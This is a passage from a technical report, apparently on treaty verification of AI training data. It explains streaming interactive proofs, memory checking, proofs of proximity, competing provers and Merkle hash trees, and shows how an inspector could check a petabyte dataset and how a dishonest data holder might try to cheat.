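### What A can do if it learns the point

Suppose A finds out that r = (2, 3). It can then work out the weights 2, −3, −4 and 6 and look for other data with the same fingerprint. Replacing 3 with 6 adds 6 to the sum, and replacing 5 with 7 subtracts 6, so the data 6, 7, 2 and 7 also give 25. A runs the honest prover's program on this invented data and claims that the circuit's output is 6 × 7 + 2 × 7 = 56 instead of 29. Every check passes, including the last one.

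The same trick works on a petabyte of data. In a copy of D, A replaces the forbidden document with harmless text, then corrects one element somewhere else to restore the sum. Finding the correction takes little more than one division, so a laptop is enough if A has r. Without r, A can't do this even with unlimited computing power.

A session of the protocol reveals most of r to A, because B has to send its challenges during the session. In the simplest case, B requests a single item. In the protocol from *Memory Delegation* (Chung, Kalai and colleagues, 2011), B sends A the line through the item's label and r, and A replies with a polynomial that gives the extension's values along that line. B checks the value at r against the fingerprint and reads off the value at the label.

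If B wants the item labelled 11, the line consists of the points (1 + t, 1 + 2t), and the correct reply is 7 + 12t + 6t². At t = 1 this equals 25, which matches the fingerprint, and at t = 0 it gives the item, 7. B describes the line without revealing which of its other 96 points is r. A false reply agrees with the true polynomial at at most two points, so it passes with probability at most 2/96, which becomes negligible in the large field.

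This is useful to an inspector because B can ask for any passage in a petabyte of data it doesn't have and be sure of getting the text its device read. A variant by Cormode, Thaler and Yi returns k consecutive items using about k + log u words of messages, where u is the number of labels.

Now suppose B requests item 00 with the same r. A receives the line through (0, 0) and (2, 3), which crosses the earlier line only at (2, 3), so A learns r. If B asks for item 11 again, A can send 8 + 11t + 6t². This still equals 25 at t = 1, so B accepts 8 as the item.

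### Sessions that can share a point

B needs a fresh point for each new session and must choose it before the pass. It can compute many fingerprints in the same pass, each at an independent point, and use one per session. A hundred fingerprints take about 40 kilobytes of memory and, at the 2011 rate, 190,000 core-hours. Once B has used them all, it has to read D again. A treaty should therefore fix the number of sessions or give B the right to another reading, and it should require A to keep D unchanged until then.

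B can use the same point for several questions if it asks them at the same time. Cormode, Thaler and Yi note that each question keeps its full guarantee if the proofs run in parallel, round by round, with the same challenges, and that this also holds for GKR. A must send its polynomials for all the questions before it sees the next challenge. B could check in one session that D contains no pathogen instructions, has the declared number of tokens, and has a licence tag on every document. But B can't reuse the point for a follow-up question prompted by one of the answers.

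Reusing r is safer when the proof is a single message from A, because B sends nothing back that could reveal r. *Practical Verified Computation* points out that B can reuse the point as long as A doesn't learn whether B accepted. A would probably find out in an inspection, but B can deal with this by abandoning the point after its first rejection. Correct proofs always pass, so A learns nothing from acceptances before its first incorrect proof, and that proof is as likely to fail as it would be with a fresh point.

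These proofs are larger and less general. For many problems, the product of B's memory and the proof's length must be at least proportional to the number of items. In the known protocol for the sum of squared frequencies, balancing the two for the petabyte would require about 100 megabytes of memory and a 200-megabyte proof. Similar protocols exist for multiplying a matrix by a vector and for some graph problems, but not for arbitrary circuits.

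### Reuse through encryption

In *Stream Verification* (2015), Thaler calls most streaming proofs "one-shot" but notes that protocols with computational soundness can usually be reused. Chung and colleagues built two kinds of reusable protocol.

In streaming delegation, B keeps a secret point r and a fingerprint as before, but encrypts what it sends with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets A compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A can therefore evaluate the extension along a line it never sees. A may still learn r bit by bit from which of its replies B rejects, and such attacks broke earlier schemes of this type. Chung and colleagues therefore replace the line with a random plane through the label and r. They prove that r then stays too uncertain for A to exploit, even if A knows all of B's verdicts. B can then ask any number of questions, one after another, with two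 messages for each.

Memory delegation replaces the secret point with a hash tree, whose root serves as a digest. B builds the tree over all the values of the data's extension. The root doesn't have to be secret, so B can reuse it freely. But B can't build the tree in one pass with little memory, because changing a single item changes the extension almost everywhere. So B has to hold the whole dataset at the start, as a customer does before uploading files to a cloud provider.

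The two-message version relies on collision-resistant hashing and on private information retrieval, a way to fetch a database entry without revealing which one. A four-message version needs only the hash function. It covers every polynomial-time computation, and B's work grows with the logarithm of the running time instead of with the circuit's depth. Using it would avoid the billions of rounds that a proof of training needs under GKR.

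All of these protocols are arguments. If A has secretly broken the encryption in streaming delegation, it can recover r from B's messages and then forge data with a division, as above. In 2011 *Practical Verified Computation* called such protocols far from practical because homomorphic encryption required so much computation. Thaler mentions a more efficient scheme, based on hash trees, that handles only lookups and range searches.

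For a treaty with a few inspections a year, B has little reason to accept the extra assumption. Each new point takes 400 bytes, and a hundred would last for decades. Reusable protocols make more sense if B expects to ask thousands of questions, each depending on the last.

### What B learns

A will want to know what it gives away, both in its messages and when the device reads D.

The messages can reveal a lot to a dishonest verifier. Suppose the agreement entitles B to one item, but B sends the line through labels 10 and 11 instead of a line through its secret point. A's reply then contains both items, 2 and 7. The polynomials in sum-check also reveal partial sums that B couldn't have computed in small memory.

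In *Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Cormode, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024) showed how to prevent this. Their definition requires the protocol to hide everything except the answer and whatever a verifier with little memory could work out from a single pass over the data. For every such verifier, honest or not, there must be a simulator with comparable memory that reads the data once, is told the answer, and imitates the conversation without A's help. A one-pass observer with limited memory must be able to tell the imitation from the real conversation only with an advantage that tends to zero as the data grows.

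The protocols use B's lack of memory in two ways. To send a value in hidden form, A transmits a long random string, then names a position in it and gives the difference between the value and the entry there. B learns the position only after the string has been sent, so its device almost certainly didn't store the entry. A can later open the value with a retrieval protocol like the one above.

To stop B from choosing its line dishonestly, A sends a list of all possible points in random order before the device reads D. The device records where its r appears. A opens its values only if B names r and r's position in the list, which B can do only for the few points it picked beforehand. The list is somewhat longer than D, but B can reuse it in several sessions.

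The method uses no cryptographic assumption, and its soundness is statistical. The original protocols cover retrieval, sum-check and the problems that reduce to them, such as counting the items in a range. In these protocols, the observer's advantage seems to shrink only polylogarithmically, so a prover that takes part in many sessions may lose its protection. Gewirtzman and Rothblum (2024) criticise this in *Zero-Knowledge in Streaming Interactive Proofs* and reduce the advantage to a negligible amount. They also extend the method to any claim that a low-depth circuit can check using a further input known only to A.

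The guarantee holds against devices whose memory is almost the square of the honest device's. If the honest device uses 400 bytes, or 3,200 bits, the limit is at most about ten million bits, a little over a megabyte. Protecting against devices with more memory requires longer messages. Ignoring constant factors, A must send about a terabyte of messages for each commitment that has to withstand a device with a terabyte of hidden memory.

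The limit applies to all of B's equipment together. If the device relays A's messages to a disk outside the building, whoever has the recording can work out the values A meant to hide, because Gewirtzman and Rothblum's commitments contain everything needed to open them. A must therefore inspect the device for storage and transmitters. Older protocols mentioned in *Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs* don't remove that need. They protect against any verifier that runs in polynomial time, if some problem is hard, but they assume the verifier already knows the input. They hide only what the verifier couldn't have computed from the input, so they aren't guaranteed to hide D.

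None of these protocols hides D from the device. Zero knowledge only limits what the device learns from A's answers beyond what it could learn by reading D once. A dishonest device could copy a few hundred bytes after a particular keyword, or count the documents that mention a certain weapon, without violating the definition, since a one-pass reader can do both without A's help. To protect D itself, A has to control what information leaves the room.

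That control conflicts with the secrecy of r. The device should leave with 384 bytes of random coordinates and eight bytes of fingerprint, and A may not look at either. A dishonest device could fill those 384 bytes with encrypted text copied from D, enough for a dozen 256-bit cryptographic keys, and A couldn't tell the difference.

B can meet this objection by fixing r before the pass. It could leave a copy of r in a sealed envelope under joint guard, and after the session the two sides would open it and compare r with the challenges B used. In Gewirtzman and Rothblum's protocol for polynomial evaluation, the verifier instead makes a cryptographic commitment to r. The commitment hides r even from a prover with unlimited computing power, so the proof stays statistically sound. The device then only has to bring out the eight-byte fingerprint, though A still needs assurance that it carries nothing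 else.

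## Reading only part of the data

Suppose B's device has read D once and left the data with A. Months later, B wants to look up a passage, or to check that A has kept D intact for the next session. B is willing to read only a small part of A's copy. How small that part can be depends on how much the device wrote down when it read D.

Computer scientists call this problem memory checking. A user leaves a large file on an untrusted server, keeps a small secret, and wants every later request to produce either the right answer or an alarm. Write n for the number of bits in the file, s for the number of secret bits, and q for the number of bits the user reads per check. Naor and Rothblum, in *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, prove that against an adversary with unlimited computing power

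s × q ≥ c · n

for some constant c greater than zero. The user may store the file in any encoding. The adversary chooses the file, controls the server and sees which positions the user reads, and the checks must keep working however often the user repeats them.

### A gigabyte of secret hashes

A simple scheme comes within a constant factor of this bound. B's device cuts D into chunks, picks a secret hash function at random, and keeps the hash of every chunk. To read an item later, B fetches the whole chunk that contains it, hashes the chunk, and compares the result with the stored hash.

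The hash function can be much simpler than SHA-256. B can treat the items in a chunk as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluate the polynomial at a secret point of the field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements. A chunk of 8 megabytes holds about 1.1 million seven-byte items, so the polynomials for two different chunks agree at no more than about 1.1 million points. An altered chunk therefore passes with probability at most 5 in 10¹³, however much computing power A has.

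One petabyte divides into 125 million chunks of 8 megabytes each. At 64 bits per hash, B needs one gigabyte of secret memory. With one megabyte of memory, the chunks would have to be 8 gigabytes long, and with one terabyte they could be as short as 8 kilobytes. The product s × q is 64n in each case, because B keeps 64 bits for each chunk. Naor and Rothblum accept an error of 5%, so they need only a constant number of bits per chunk.

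B's requests contain only chunk numbers, which reveal nothing about the secret point, so B can keep making them until its first rejection. But B must carry a gigabyte out of A's building without letting A look at it. A dishonest device could fill that gigabyte with about 200 million tokens of copied text, whereas a streaming fingerprint has room for only a few hundred bytes. A would probably insist on keeping the secret memory in a sealed box on its own premises.

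### Why the product cannot be much smaller

Naor and Rothblum derive their bound from a problem called equality testing. Two people each hold a string of n bits, and each sends one message to a referee, who must decide whether the strings are equal. If the two shared secret random numbers, each could send a short hash. Without such numbers, each can encode their string with an error-correcting code, which turns different strings into codewords that differ in many positions, and write the codeword into a rectangular grid. One sends a random row and the other a random column, and the referee compares the two values for the cell where they cross. A few repetitions expose any difference between the strings.

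The length of the row times the length of the column equals the size of the grid, which is proportional to n. Babai and Kimmel proved that no protocol can reduce this product by more than a constant factor.

Suppose B had a memory checker with a much smaller product s × q. The first person could act as B when it reads the data, using their own string as the data, and send the referee B's s secret bits. The second could act as A's storage, holding the other string, and send the q bits that B would read. The referee would then finish B's check, which passes if the strings are equal and fails if they differ. The two people would have solved the puzzle with shorter messages than it requires, so no such checker exists.

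This argument works only if the positions B reads don't depend on its secret, because the second person doesn't know the secret. Naor and Rothblum show how much such dependence can help. Suppose A stores D in a code that doubles its length and allows full recovery as long as fewer than 5% of the bits are wrong. During its pass, B's device secretly records the correct values at 541 random positions in the codeword. To make D unrecoverable, A has to change at least 5% of the bits, and the chance that it changes none of the recorded ones is at most 0.95⁵⁴¹, which is below 2⁻⁴⁰. The positions and their values take up 3.7 kilobytes.

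B can use this secret only once, because after the check A knows which positions B recorded and can change all the others. Naor and Rothblum's full proof generalises this attack by having A serve the correct data for a number of checks proportional to s, learn to predict where B will read next, and then swap the data. A treaty that needs few checks can avoid the attack, since fresh positions for a hundred checks fit into 370 kilobytes. These checks show that A still has D, but they don't let B look up a passage of its choice.

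The streaming fingerprint allows lookups with about 400 bytes of secret memory and a reply of about 400 bytes from A. The product of the two, in bits, is about ten million, far below n = 8 × 10¹⁵. This is not a contradiction, because B has to discard the secret point after one session. The protocol also needs an active prover to compute the few values that B requests. A disk could not replace the prover, because it can only return what has been written on it, and a table with every value of D's multilinear extension would have about 2³⁰⁵⁰ entries. Memory checking only requires A to keep a disk running, and B can use the same secret for any number of checks, but that secret has to be larger.

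### Shorter secrets under an assumption

A computer can evaluate a one-way function f quickly, but no efficient algorithm can invert it. Given f(x) for a random x, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces the same output. Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist but haven't proved it.

If pseudorandom functions exist, B can replace the gigabyte with a 256-bit key. While reading D, the device uses the key to compute a 128-bit tag for each 4-kilobyte page from the page's number and contents. A stores the tags, which add 3.9 terabytes to the petabyte. B can later fetch any page with its tag, recompute the tag and check that the two match. To alter a page undetected, A would have to predict the keyed function's output for an input whose tag it has never seen.

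Naor and Rothblum also prove a converse. Any checker with s × q below a certain constant fraction of n, even one secure only against efficient adversaries, would give a one-way function. This function would be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, though perhaps not for all. B therefore can't hope for a design that saves most of the memory, allows unlimited checks and needs no assumption.

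Data that changes is harder to protect, because A can return an old version of a page with its old tag, which was once correct. Dwork, Naor and colleagues, in *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?*, attribute the overhead of known checkers to these replay attacks. These checkers track the latest versions with a tree, so the number of reads grows with the tree's height. Dwork and colleagues proved that this overhead is nearly unavoidable for checkers that always visit the same places for the same request.

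The general question stayed open for more than thirty years after researchers first posed it in 1991. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, settled it with the bound

p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q),

where p is the size of the trusted local memory and q is the number of reads and writes per request. If p is at most n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, then q must be at least of order log n / log log n, which is about nine for a petabyte. The bound holds under any cryptographic assumption, and for checkers that choose their positions at random or adapt them to what they have read.

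A frozen training set has no older versions, so the page tags are enough. The bound matters if A keeps adding web pages or deleting personal records. It also matters for the model's weights, which change at every training step. For data that users read often and rarely update, Dwork and colleagues give a tree with d branches at each node. Reading takes about log_d n operations, and writing takes d times as many. With a thousand branches, a tree over the petabyte's pages is four levels high instead of 38 for a binary tree, but each update takes thousands of operations.

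B can avoid both the assumption and the large secret if it can wait to learn of errors. An offline memory checker reports only at the end of a long series of requests whether any answer was wrong. It needs a secret of logarithmic size and, on average, a constant number of operations per request, and its guarantee is statistical. The checker wouldn't help B look up a few passages of D, because the final check may require another pass over everything stored. But a sealed device with little memory could use A's disks as scratch space for a long computation, such as a search for duplicates, and check at the end whether the disks had returned any wrong data.

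### Random samples

Each of these methods requires a first pass over all of D. If A never allows one, B starts without notes and may have to rely on a sample.

Suppose a fraction d of the documents break the rule, and B reads k documents chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them breaks the rule is

1 − (1 − d)^k ≈ 1 − e^(−dk),

so B needs about 3/d documents for a 95% chance of catching A. At an assumed average of 5 kilobytes per document, a petabyte holds 200 billion documents.

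| Forbidden documents | Chance that 10,000 reads find one | Reads needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion (1%) | almost certain | 299 |
| 200 million | 99.995% | 2,995 |
| 20 million | 63% | 30,000 |
| 200,000 | 1% | 3 million |
| 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 20 million | 190 billion |

The size of D hardly matters for claims about proportions. A few thousand documents are enough to check that less than 1% of the data is in a certain language, whether D takes up a gigabyte or a petabyte. Sampling is less reliable for enforcing the pathogen rule. A could include two hundred thousand forbidden documents, and the sample would miss them all 99 times out of 100. That many documents amount to a gigabyte of text, which could hold a large technical library.

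Even the figures in the table assume that A can't react to B's choices. If B names document 81,204,377 and A's computer then fetches it, A can substitute a harmless document. To prevent this, B would have to take joint custody of the fifty drives that hold D before it draws any document numbers, and read the drives with its own equipment.

### Proofs that the data is close to valid

Some rules can't be checked one document at a time. A small sample can't show whether D contains exact duplicates of a few documents, or whether its token count is right. *Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) describes proofs in which a prover helps the sampling verifier check such claims.

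A dataset is δ-far from valid if A would have to change more than a fraction δ of its bits to make it valid. In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier must accept valid data with probability at least 2/3 when A is honest, and reject δ-far data with probability at least 2/3 whatever A does. Repeating the proof reduces both error probabilities. The verifier may accept or reject invalid data that is close to valid. For every property in the class NC, Rothblum and colleagues give a proof in which the verifier reads roughly √n of the dataset's n bits and exchanges roughly √n bits of messages with A. A two-round version needs about n^(3/4) bits of each. For a petabyte, √n bits is 11 megabytes and n^(3/4) bits is 106 gigabytes.

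Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, explains how the protocol handles GKR's final claim about the data. B can't check the claim exactly without reading all of D, but it can sample D to test whether D is close to a dataset that satisfies the claim. This test may accept a false claim, because so many datasets are close to D that one of them may satisfy the claim by chance, and B can't distinguish that dataset from D by sampling.

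The remedy is to run many copies of GKR in parallel, which leaves the verifier with claims about many random points. If D is far from valid, every dataset close to D is invalid too, and each will probably violate at least one of the claims. With enough copies, the probability that any nearby dataset satisfies all the claims is small.

The second stage checks whether D is close to a dataset with the claimed values. In *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead* (Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020), A states how much each half of D contributes to each value. B checks that these contributions are consistent with the claimed values, draws random coefficients, and adds the two halves with those weights. This gives a string half as long, with its own claimed values. They repeat the step until the string is short enough for A to send, and B then compares a few of its positions with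 the parts of D that went into them.

Each position the verifier reads in the shorter string requires B more reads of D, so the share of wrong positions has to grow as the string shrinks. Rothblum and Rothblum use a technique that amplifies distance to make the share grow as fast as the string shrinks. Their protocol reads q bits and exchanges (n/q) · polylog(n) bits. Under a reasonable cryptographic assumption, the number of bits read times the number exchanged can't be much below n for some claims in NC.

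The polylogarithmic factors are large in practice. For a rule-checking circuit with ten thousand layers, one run of GKR over the field with 2¹²⁷ − 1 elements takes 67 megabytes of messages and has a soundness error of about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Changing up to 40,000 bits of D, or five kilobytes, gives about 2^1,560,000 different datasets, and B needs about 15,000 parallel runs to rule them all out. The table repeats this estimate for larger violations, measured by how much of the dataset A would have to change to make it valid. The reading column omits constant and logarithmic factors.

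| Smallest violation that B catches | Data that B reads | Parallel runs of GKR | A's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kB | 25 GB | 15,000 | 1 TB |
| 1 MB | 125 MB | 2.4 million | 160 TB |
| 11 MB | 11 MB | 24 million | 1,600 TB |

In the balanced case in the last row, A would send more data than D contains. In the first row, B would read only 25 gigabytes, but these are 200 billion single bits scattered over the drives. A drive that delivers data in 4-kilobyte pages would have to fetch more than half of its pages, so B would save little time. The advantage is that B would need permission to read only one bit in 40,000 of D directly, although A's terabyte of messages would reveal more.

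A verifier that chooses which positions to read can steer towards documents it wants to see, which some might object to. *Sample-Based Proofs of Proximity* covers verifiers that receive random positions instead of choosing them. With an untrusted prover's help, such a verifier can imitate one that does choose, with an overhead of roughly √n for some families of claims. The paper also shows that interaction is essential for some claims in this setting.

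"Close to valid" is a poor guarantee for the pathogen rule because it measures a violation by the number of bits that separate D from a valid dataset, which has little to do with the harm the text could do. If deleting two sentences would make a document acceptable, the distance may be only a few hundred bits. To catch a violation of 400 bits, B would have to read at least 2.5 terabytes, again one bit at a time. Redrafting the rule doesn't remove the problem, since a small edit can always make a document that barely breaks the rule acceptable.

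### Data that arrives encoded

An error-correcting code can close this gap. If B could sample from a codeword of D instead of from D itself, a single forbidden document would affect a large share of the codeword's positions.

*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) introduced holographic proofs, which let a checker read only part of the data. The checker receives the input in an error-correcting code, along with a long proof string, and reads a few positions of each. Its running time is polylogarithmic in the length of the computation. If it accepts for more than 1% of its random choices, the input is within 1% of the codeword of a true statement, and anyone can recover that statement. Babai and colleagues note that without the code, the proof could be a correct proof of a slightly different statement, and a fast checker wouldn't notice.

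"Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time" describes one reliable personal computer monitoring many supercomputers. The data must first be encoded with an error-correcting code, and it is hard for B to find someone to do this. A could leave out the forbidden document before encoding the data, just as it can before computing a digest. If B's device does the encoding instead, it has to read all of D.

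A computation of N steps also needs a proof string of about N^(1+ε) symbols, and a smaller ε makes the checker slower. For a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the string would take at least a trillion petabytes at one byte per symbol. Babai and colleagues suggest that the prover could run a program that computes any symbol on request instead of writing the string down. But such a program can adapt each answer to earlier questions. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the guarantee fails unless the verifier holds the whole string or knows that the prover can't change it once the questions begin.

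### Two provers who cannot talk

Babai and colleagues handle an adaptive program by running a separate replica of it. The checker sends all its questions to the original, then sends one of them, chosen at random, to the replica. The checker rejects if the two answers differ.

The replica receives only one question and has no information about the others put to the original, so its answers behave like entries in a fixed table. If the original's answer to at least one of 100 questions differs from the table, the replica exposes the difference with probability at least 1%. If the original deviates in every repetition, about 2,760 repetitions, each with a fresh replica, reduce the chance of missing it to 2⁻⁴⁰. If its answers all match the table, they don't depend on the other questions, and the ordinary analysis of holographic proofs applies.

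Physically separating the two machines fixes the data and the proof, as a commitment would, but without a hash function. The guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power. The machines may agree on any strategy beforehand, but they must not exchange any useful message during the questioning.

Between states, this would require two machines, each with its own copy of D and enough computing power to produce the answers. B's inspectors would have to confirm that no cable, radio link or shared power line connects the machines, while A's inspectors made sure that the data stayed inside. B could also require the machines to be 1,000 kilometres apart and to return each answer within three milliseconds. Light takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel that far, so the machines couldn't consult each other before answering. But an honest prover would also find it hard to compute an answer from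 a petabyte of data in that time.

The two machines must stay separated for the whole session, and the separation binds A only during that session. A hash that B received in January still binds A in June, but two machines that agreed with each other in January can both hold data in June that differs from January's. As with a digest, A could also load a cleaned copy of D onto both machines.

### Two provers who disagree

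B could rely on a conflict of interest instead of isolating two machines that belong to A. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) studies a verifier with two provers, one arguing that a circuit outputs 0 and the other that it outputs 1. One prover is honest, but the verifier doesn't know which. Such protocols are also called refereed games. Kol and Raz had in mind a customer who sends the same calculation to two competing cloud companies.

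For a circuit of depth d and size S, the protocol takes r rounds and d^(1/r) · polylog(S) bits of messages, for any r the designers choose. With r of order log d / log log S, the messages are only polylogarithmic in S. For a training circuit with a billion layers and 10²⁷ operations, log d / log log S is about five, while GKR with a single prover would need 1.2 × 10¹¹ rounds.

The verifier in this protocol still needs the value of the encoded input at one random point. Kol and Raz assume that it can obtain this value. If B has a secret fingerprint, it can use that. If not, B can use the provers' disagreement, provided that both provers hold D and B can inspect single items of it. Suppose the provers give different values for the extension at r. Each value is a weighted sum over all the items, so B asks each prover to split its sum into two parts, one for each half of the data. The provers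 must disagree about at least one part, which B has them split again. After 50 splits, they disagree about a single byte, and B looks it up on the drive.

This would let B settle a claim about a petabyte of data by reading one byte, with no assumption about anyone's computing power. It works only if one of the provers is honest, so A can't run both. The second prover would have to be a neutral agency or a third state with its own full copy of D, and to dispute a claim about training it would need a computing cluster able to repeat the run. For the pathogen rule, an agency with that much access could skip the protocol, search D itself and tell B which document to open.

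## Accepting a hash tree instead of the data

If State A lets nobody else read D, B has to work from a digest that A supplies. A single SHA-256 hash of the whole petabyte would commit A to the data, but B would need all 10¹⁵ bytes to check even one sentence against it. Ralph Merkle's hash tree, devised in 1979, avoids this. Its root is also a digest of all the data, but A can show that any one piece is included by sending a few more hashes.

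### Building the tree

A cuts D into pieces of equal length and hashes each one. It then hashes neighbouring pairs of these hashes and repeats this on the results until only one hash, the root, is left.

As a small example, A holds the values 3, 5, 2 and 7 and uses the toy hash function H(x, y) = 10x + y² modulo 97, without hashing single values first. The pair (3, 5) gives 55 and the pair (2, 7) gives 69. For the root, A computes 10 × 55 + 69² = 5,311, which leaves remainder 73 when divided by 97, and sends 73 to B. If B later asks for the third item, A sends 2 along with the two values B needs to recompute the root, 7 and 55. B computes H(2, 7) = 69 and H(55, 69) = 73, which matches the root, so B accepts. The item's binary label, 10, determines whether each value A supplies goes on the left or the right.

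A petabyte split into one-megabyte pieces gives a tree with 10⁹ leaves. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than 10⁹, the tree has 30 levels. To open a piece, A sends the piece and one 32-byte hash per level, which adds 960 bytes to the piece. B needs to keep only the 32-byte root.

| Piece size | Pieces | Levels | Hashes sent with a piece | Storage for the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 10⁶ | 20 | 640 bytes | 64 MB |
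| 1 MB | 10⁹ | 30 | 960 bytes | 64 GB |
| 4 kB | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 38 | 1,216 bytes | 16 TB |

Smaller pieces reveal less of D at each opening. The hashes can also reveal information, because B could hash a web page it suspects A of using and compare the result with a neighbouring leaf. A can prevent this by adding 32 random bytes to every piece before hashing it. B should fix the number of levels in advance, because otherwise A could pass off a pair of hashes as a piece of data.

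Hashing the petabyte takes about 280 core-hours, assuming each core hashes one gigabyte per second. The levels above the leaves add about 0.01% to that. Ten cores can keep up with a stream of ten gigabytes per second, so A could build the tree during the 28 hours it takes to read the data. Cormode and colleagues point out that maintaining a hash tree takes memory proportional to the tree's size, but here A provides that memory. A device that computes only the root can discard each pair of hashes after combining them, so it needs to hold only about one hash per level.

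B's own device could therefore compute the root if A let it read D once. This would solve a problem with the secret fingerprint, which requires A to let a few hundred bytes leave the room unseen. A can also compute the root and compare it with the device's 32 bytes, so those bytes can't hide smuggled text. In exchange, B gives up the statistical guarantee.

### Why a short commitment can't bind an unlimited prover

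Datasets far outnumber digests, with an average of 2^(n−256) datasets of n bits for each 256-bit digest. At most 2²⁵⁶ datasets, a fraction 2^(256−n) of the total, can have a digest that no other dataset shares. In the toy tree, 88,529,281 datasets share 97 roots, an average of about 913,000 per root.

The other datasets with A's digest can look ordinary. Suppose A has a harmless dataset with 300 places where either of two synonyms would do. That gives 2³⁰⁰ harmless versions, and if the hash function spreads them evenly, about 2⁴⁴ of them have the same digest as A's real, forbidden dataset. With unlimited computing power, A could find one by trying every version.

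B can't do better by conversing with A, for instance by asking random questions about D before accepting the commitment, because the same counting argument applies. Suppose A sends c bits in total, and an honest A's replies depend only on D and B's questions. For any fixed choice of B's random numbers, there are at most 2ᶜ possible conversations, so at most 2ᶜ of the 2ⁿ datasets lead to a conversation that no other dataset produces.

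Suppose A draws a dataset x at random, commits to it honestly, and then searches for a different dataset x′ for which an honest A would have given the same replies to the same questions. A needs only the conversation for this search, not B's secret random numbers. If x′ exists, B is in the same position as if A had committed to x′ from the start, so if B always accepts honest openings, it must accept x′ as well as x. The probability that no such x′ exists is at most 2^(c−n). Even if A sent only five bytes less than the whole petabyte, it could open the commitment to different data in all but one case in a trillion.

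B can't avoid this problem by occasionally rejecting honest openings. If A picks at random from all the datasets that fit the conversation, its choice is as likely as x to have been the original, so B accepts it just as often.

The argument assumes that everything B knows about D came from A's messages. That isn't true of the secret fingerprint, which B computed from the data itself. Many datasets share each fingerprint too, but which ones depends on the hidden point r, so A has no way to test whether it has found a match. With a public hash function, A can test as many candidates as its computers allow. (Hiding the random numbers has its own price, since the s × q bound applies when B uses a reusable secret to check stored data.)

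Proofs have a similar limit. In *Probabilistically Checkable Arguments for all NP*, Ben-David (2024) recounts Fortnow and Santhanam's theorem about proof strings that a verifier checks by reading a few positions. Under this theorem, when a statement is long but the evidence for it, called the witness, is short, such strings can't always be nearly as short as the witness unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Ben-David constructs strings that are this short but have only computational soundness.

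### From two openings to a collision

The tree does bind a prover who can't find collisions, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. If A could open one position in two ways, with different pieces and two lists of hashes that both lead to the root, B could find a collision by comparing the two computations from the root down. The computations start from different pieces but end at the same root, so at some step they must produce the same hash from different inputs.

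In the toy tree, A can open the third item as 6 by sending 6, 3 and 55, because H(6, 3) = 60 + 9 = 69. The root is still 73, and the pairs (2, 7) and (6, 3) collide. In a tree with 30 levels, finding the collision from a false opening like this takes a few dozen hash evaluations. Any method of cheating with the tree is therefore also a method of finding collisions that takes almost the same amount of computation.

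Cryptographers state the collision-resistance assumption for a hash function drawn at random from a family. They do this because, for a single fixed function such as SHA-256, a short program that prints a collision exists, even if nobody knows it. B can make a similar random choice by sending A a random 32-byte string that A must put in front of everything it hashes. A collision that A had prepared earlier would then be useless, though a fast general method for finding collisions would still work.

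The generic attack treats the hash function as a black box and needs about 2¹²⁸ evaluations, because k hashes form about k²/2 pairs and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Known methods for running it need little memory and divide the work among many machines.

A quantum algorithm published by Brassard, Høyer and Tapp in the 1990s reduces the number of evaluations to about 2⁸⁵, but it needs a table of about 2⁸⁵ hashes, or 1.6 trillion petabytes, that the quantum computer can consult in superposition. In 2017, Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher found a compromise that takes about 2¹⁰² steps and stores 2⁵¹ hashes, or 83 petabytes, in ordinary memory. Daniel Bernstein has argued that the older algorithm is no threat in practice, because the same amount of hardware could be used as 2⁸⁵ ordinary processors, which would find a collision after 2⁴³ evaluations each.

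| Digest length | Hashes sent with a piece (30 levels) | Classical attack | Quantum attack, huge table | Quantum attack, smaller table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 960 bytes | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁸⁵ steps, 2⁸⁵ entries | 2¹⁰² steps, 2⁵¹ entries |
| 384 bits | 1,440 bytes | 2¹⁹² | 2¹²⁸ steps, 2¹²⁸ entries | 2¹⁵⁴ steps, 2⁷⁷ entries |
| 512 bits | 1,920 bytes | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁷¹ steps, 2¹⁷¹ entries | 2²⁰⁵ steps, 2¹⁰² entries |

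A treaty that has to last for decades might as well use 384-bit or 512-bit hashes, since they add less than a kilobyte to each opening.

A can exploit a collision only if it has both versions of a piece ready before it sends the root. If A committed honestly in 2027 and someone learns to find collisions in 2040, A still can't replace its old data. It would need a second preimage, a new input that matches an existing hash. A generic search for one takes 2²⁵⁶ evaluations for a 256-bit hash, or about 2²²⁶ if replacing any one of a billion pieces is enough. A quantum computer would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to replace a particular piece.

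### How far to trust the hash function

Hash functions have failed before because of design flaws, and a longer digest may not protect against these. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992. Hans Dobbertin found collisions in its inner function in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found them in the whole function in 2004. For SHA-1, a US standard from 1995, Wang and colleagues described an attack in 2005 that was faster than the generic one but still required too much computation to carry out. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues produced the first collision in 2017, using two different PDF files.

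Outsiders therefore had eight years' warning for MD5 and twelve for SHA-1. Later versions of these attacks would help A cheat. A could choose two texts, one harmless and one forbidden, and append a short block of meaningless bytes to each so that the hashes match, and few inspectors would notice those bytes in a petabyte of web pages.

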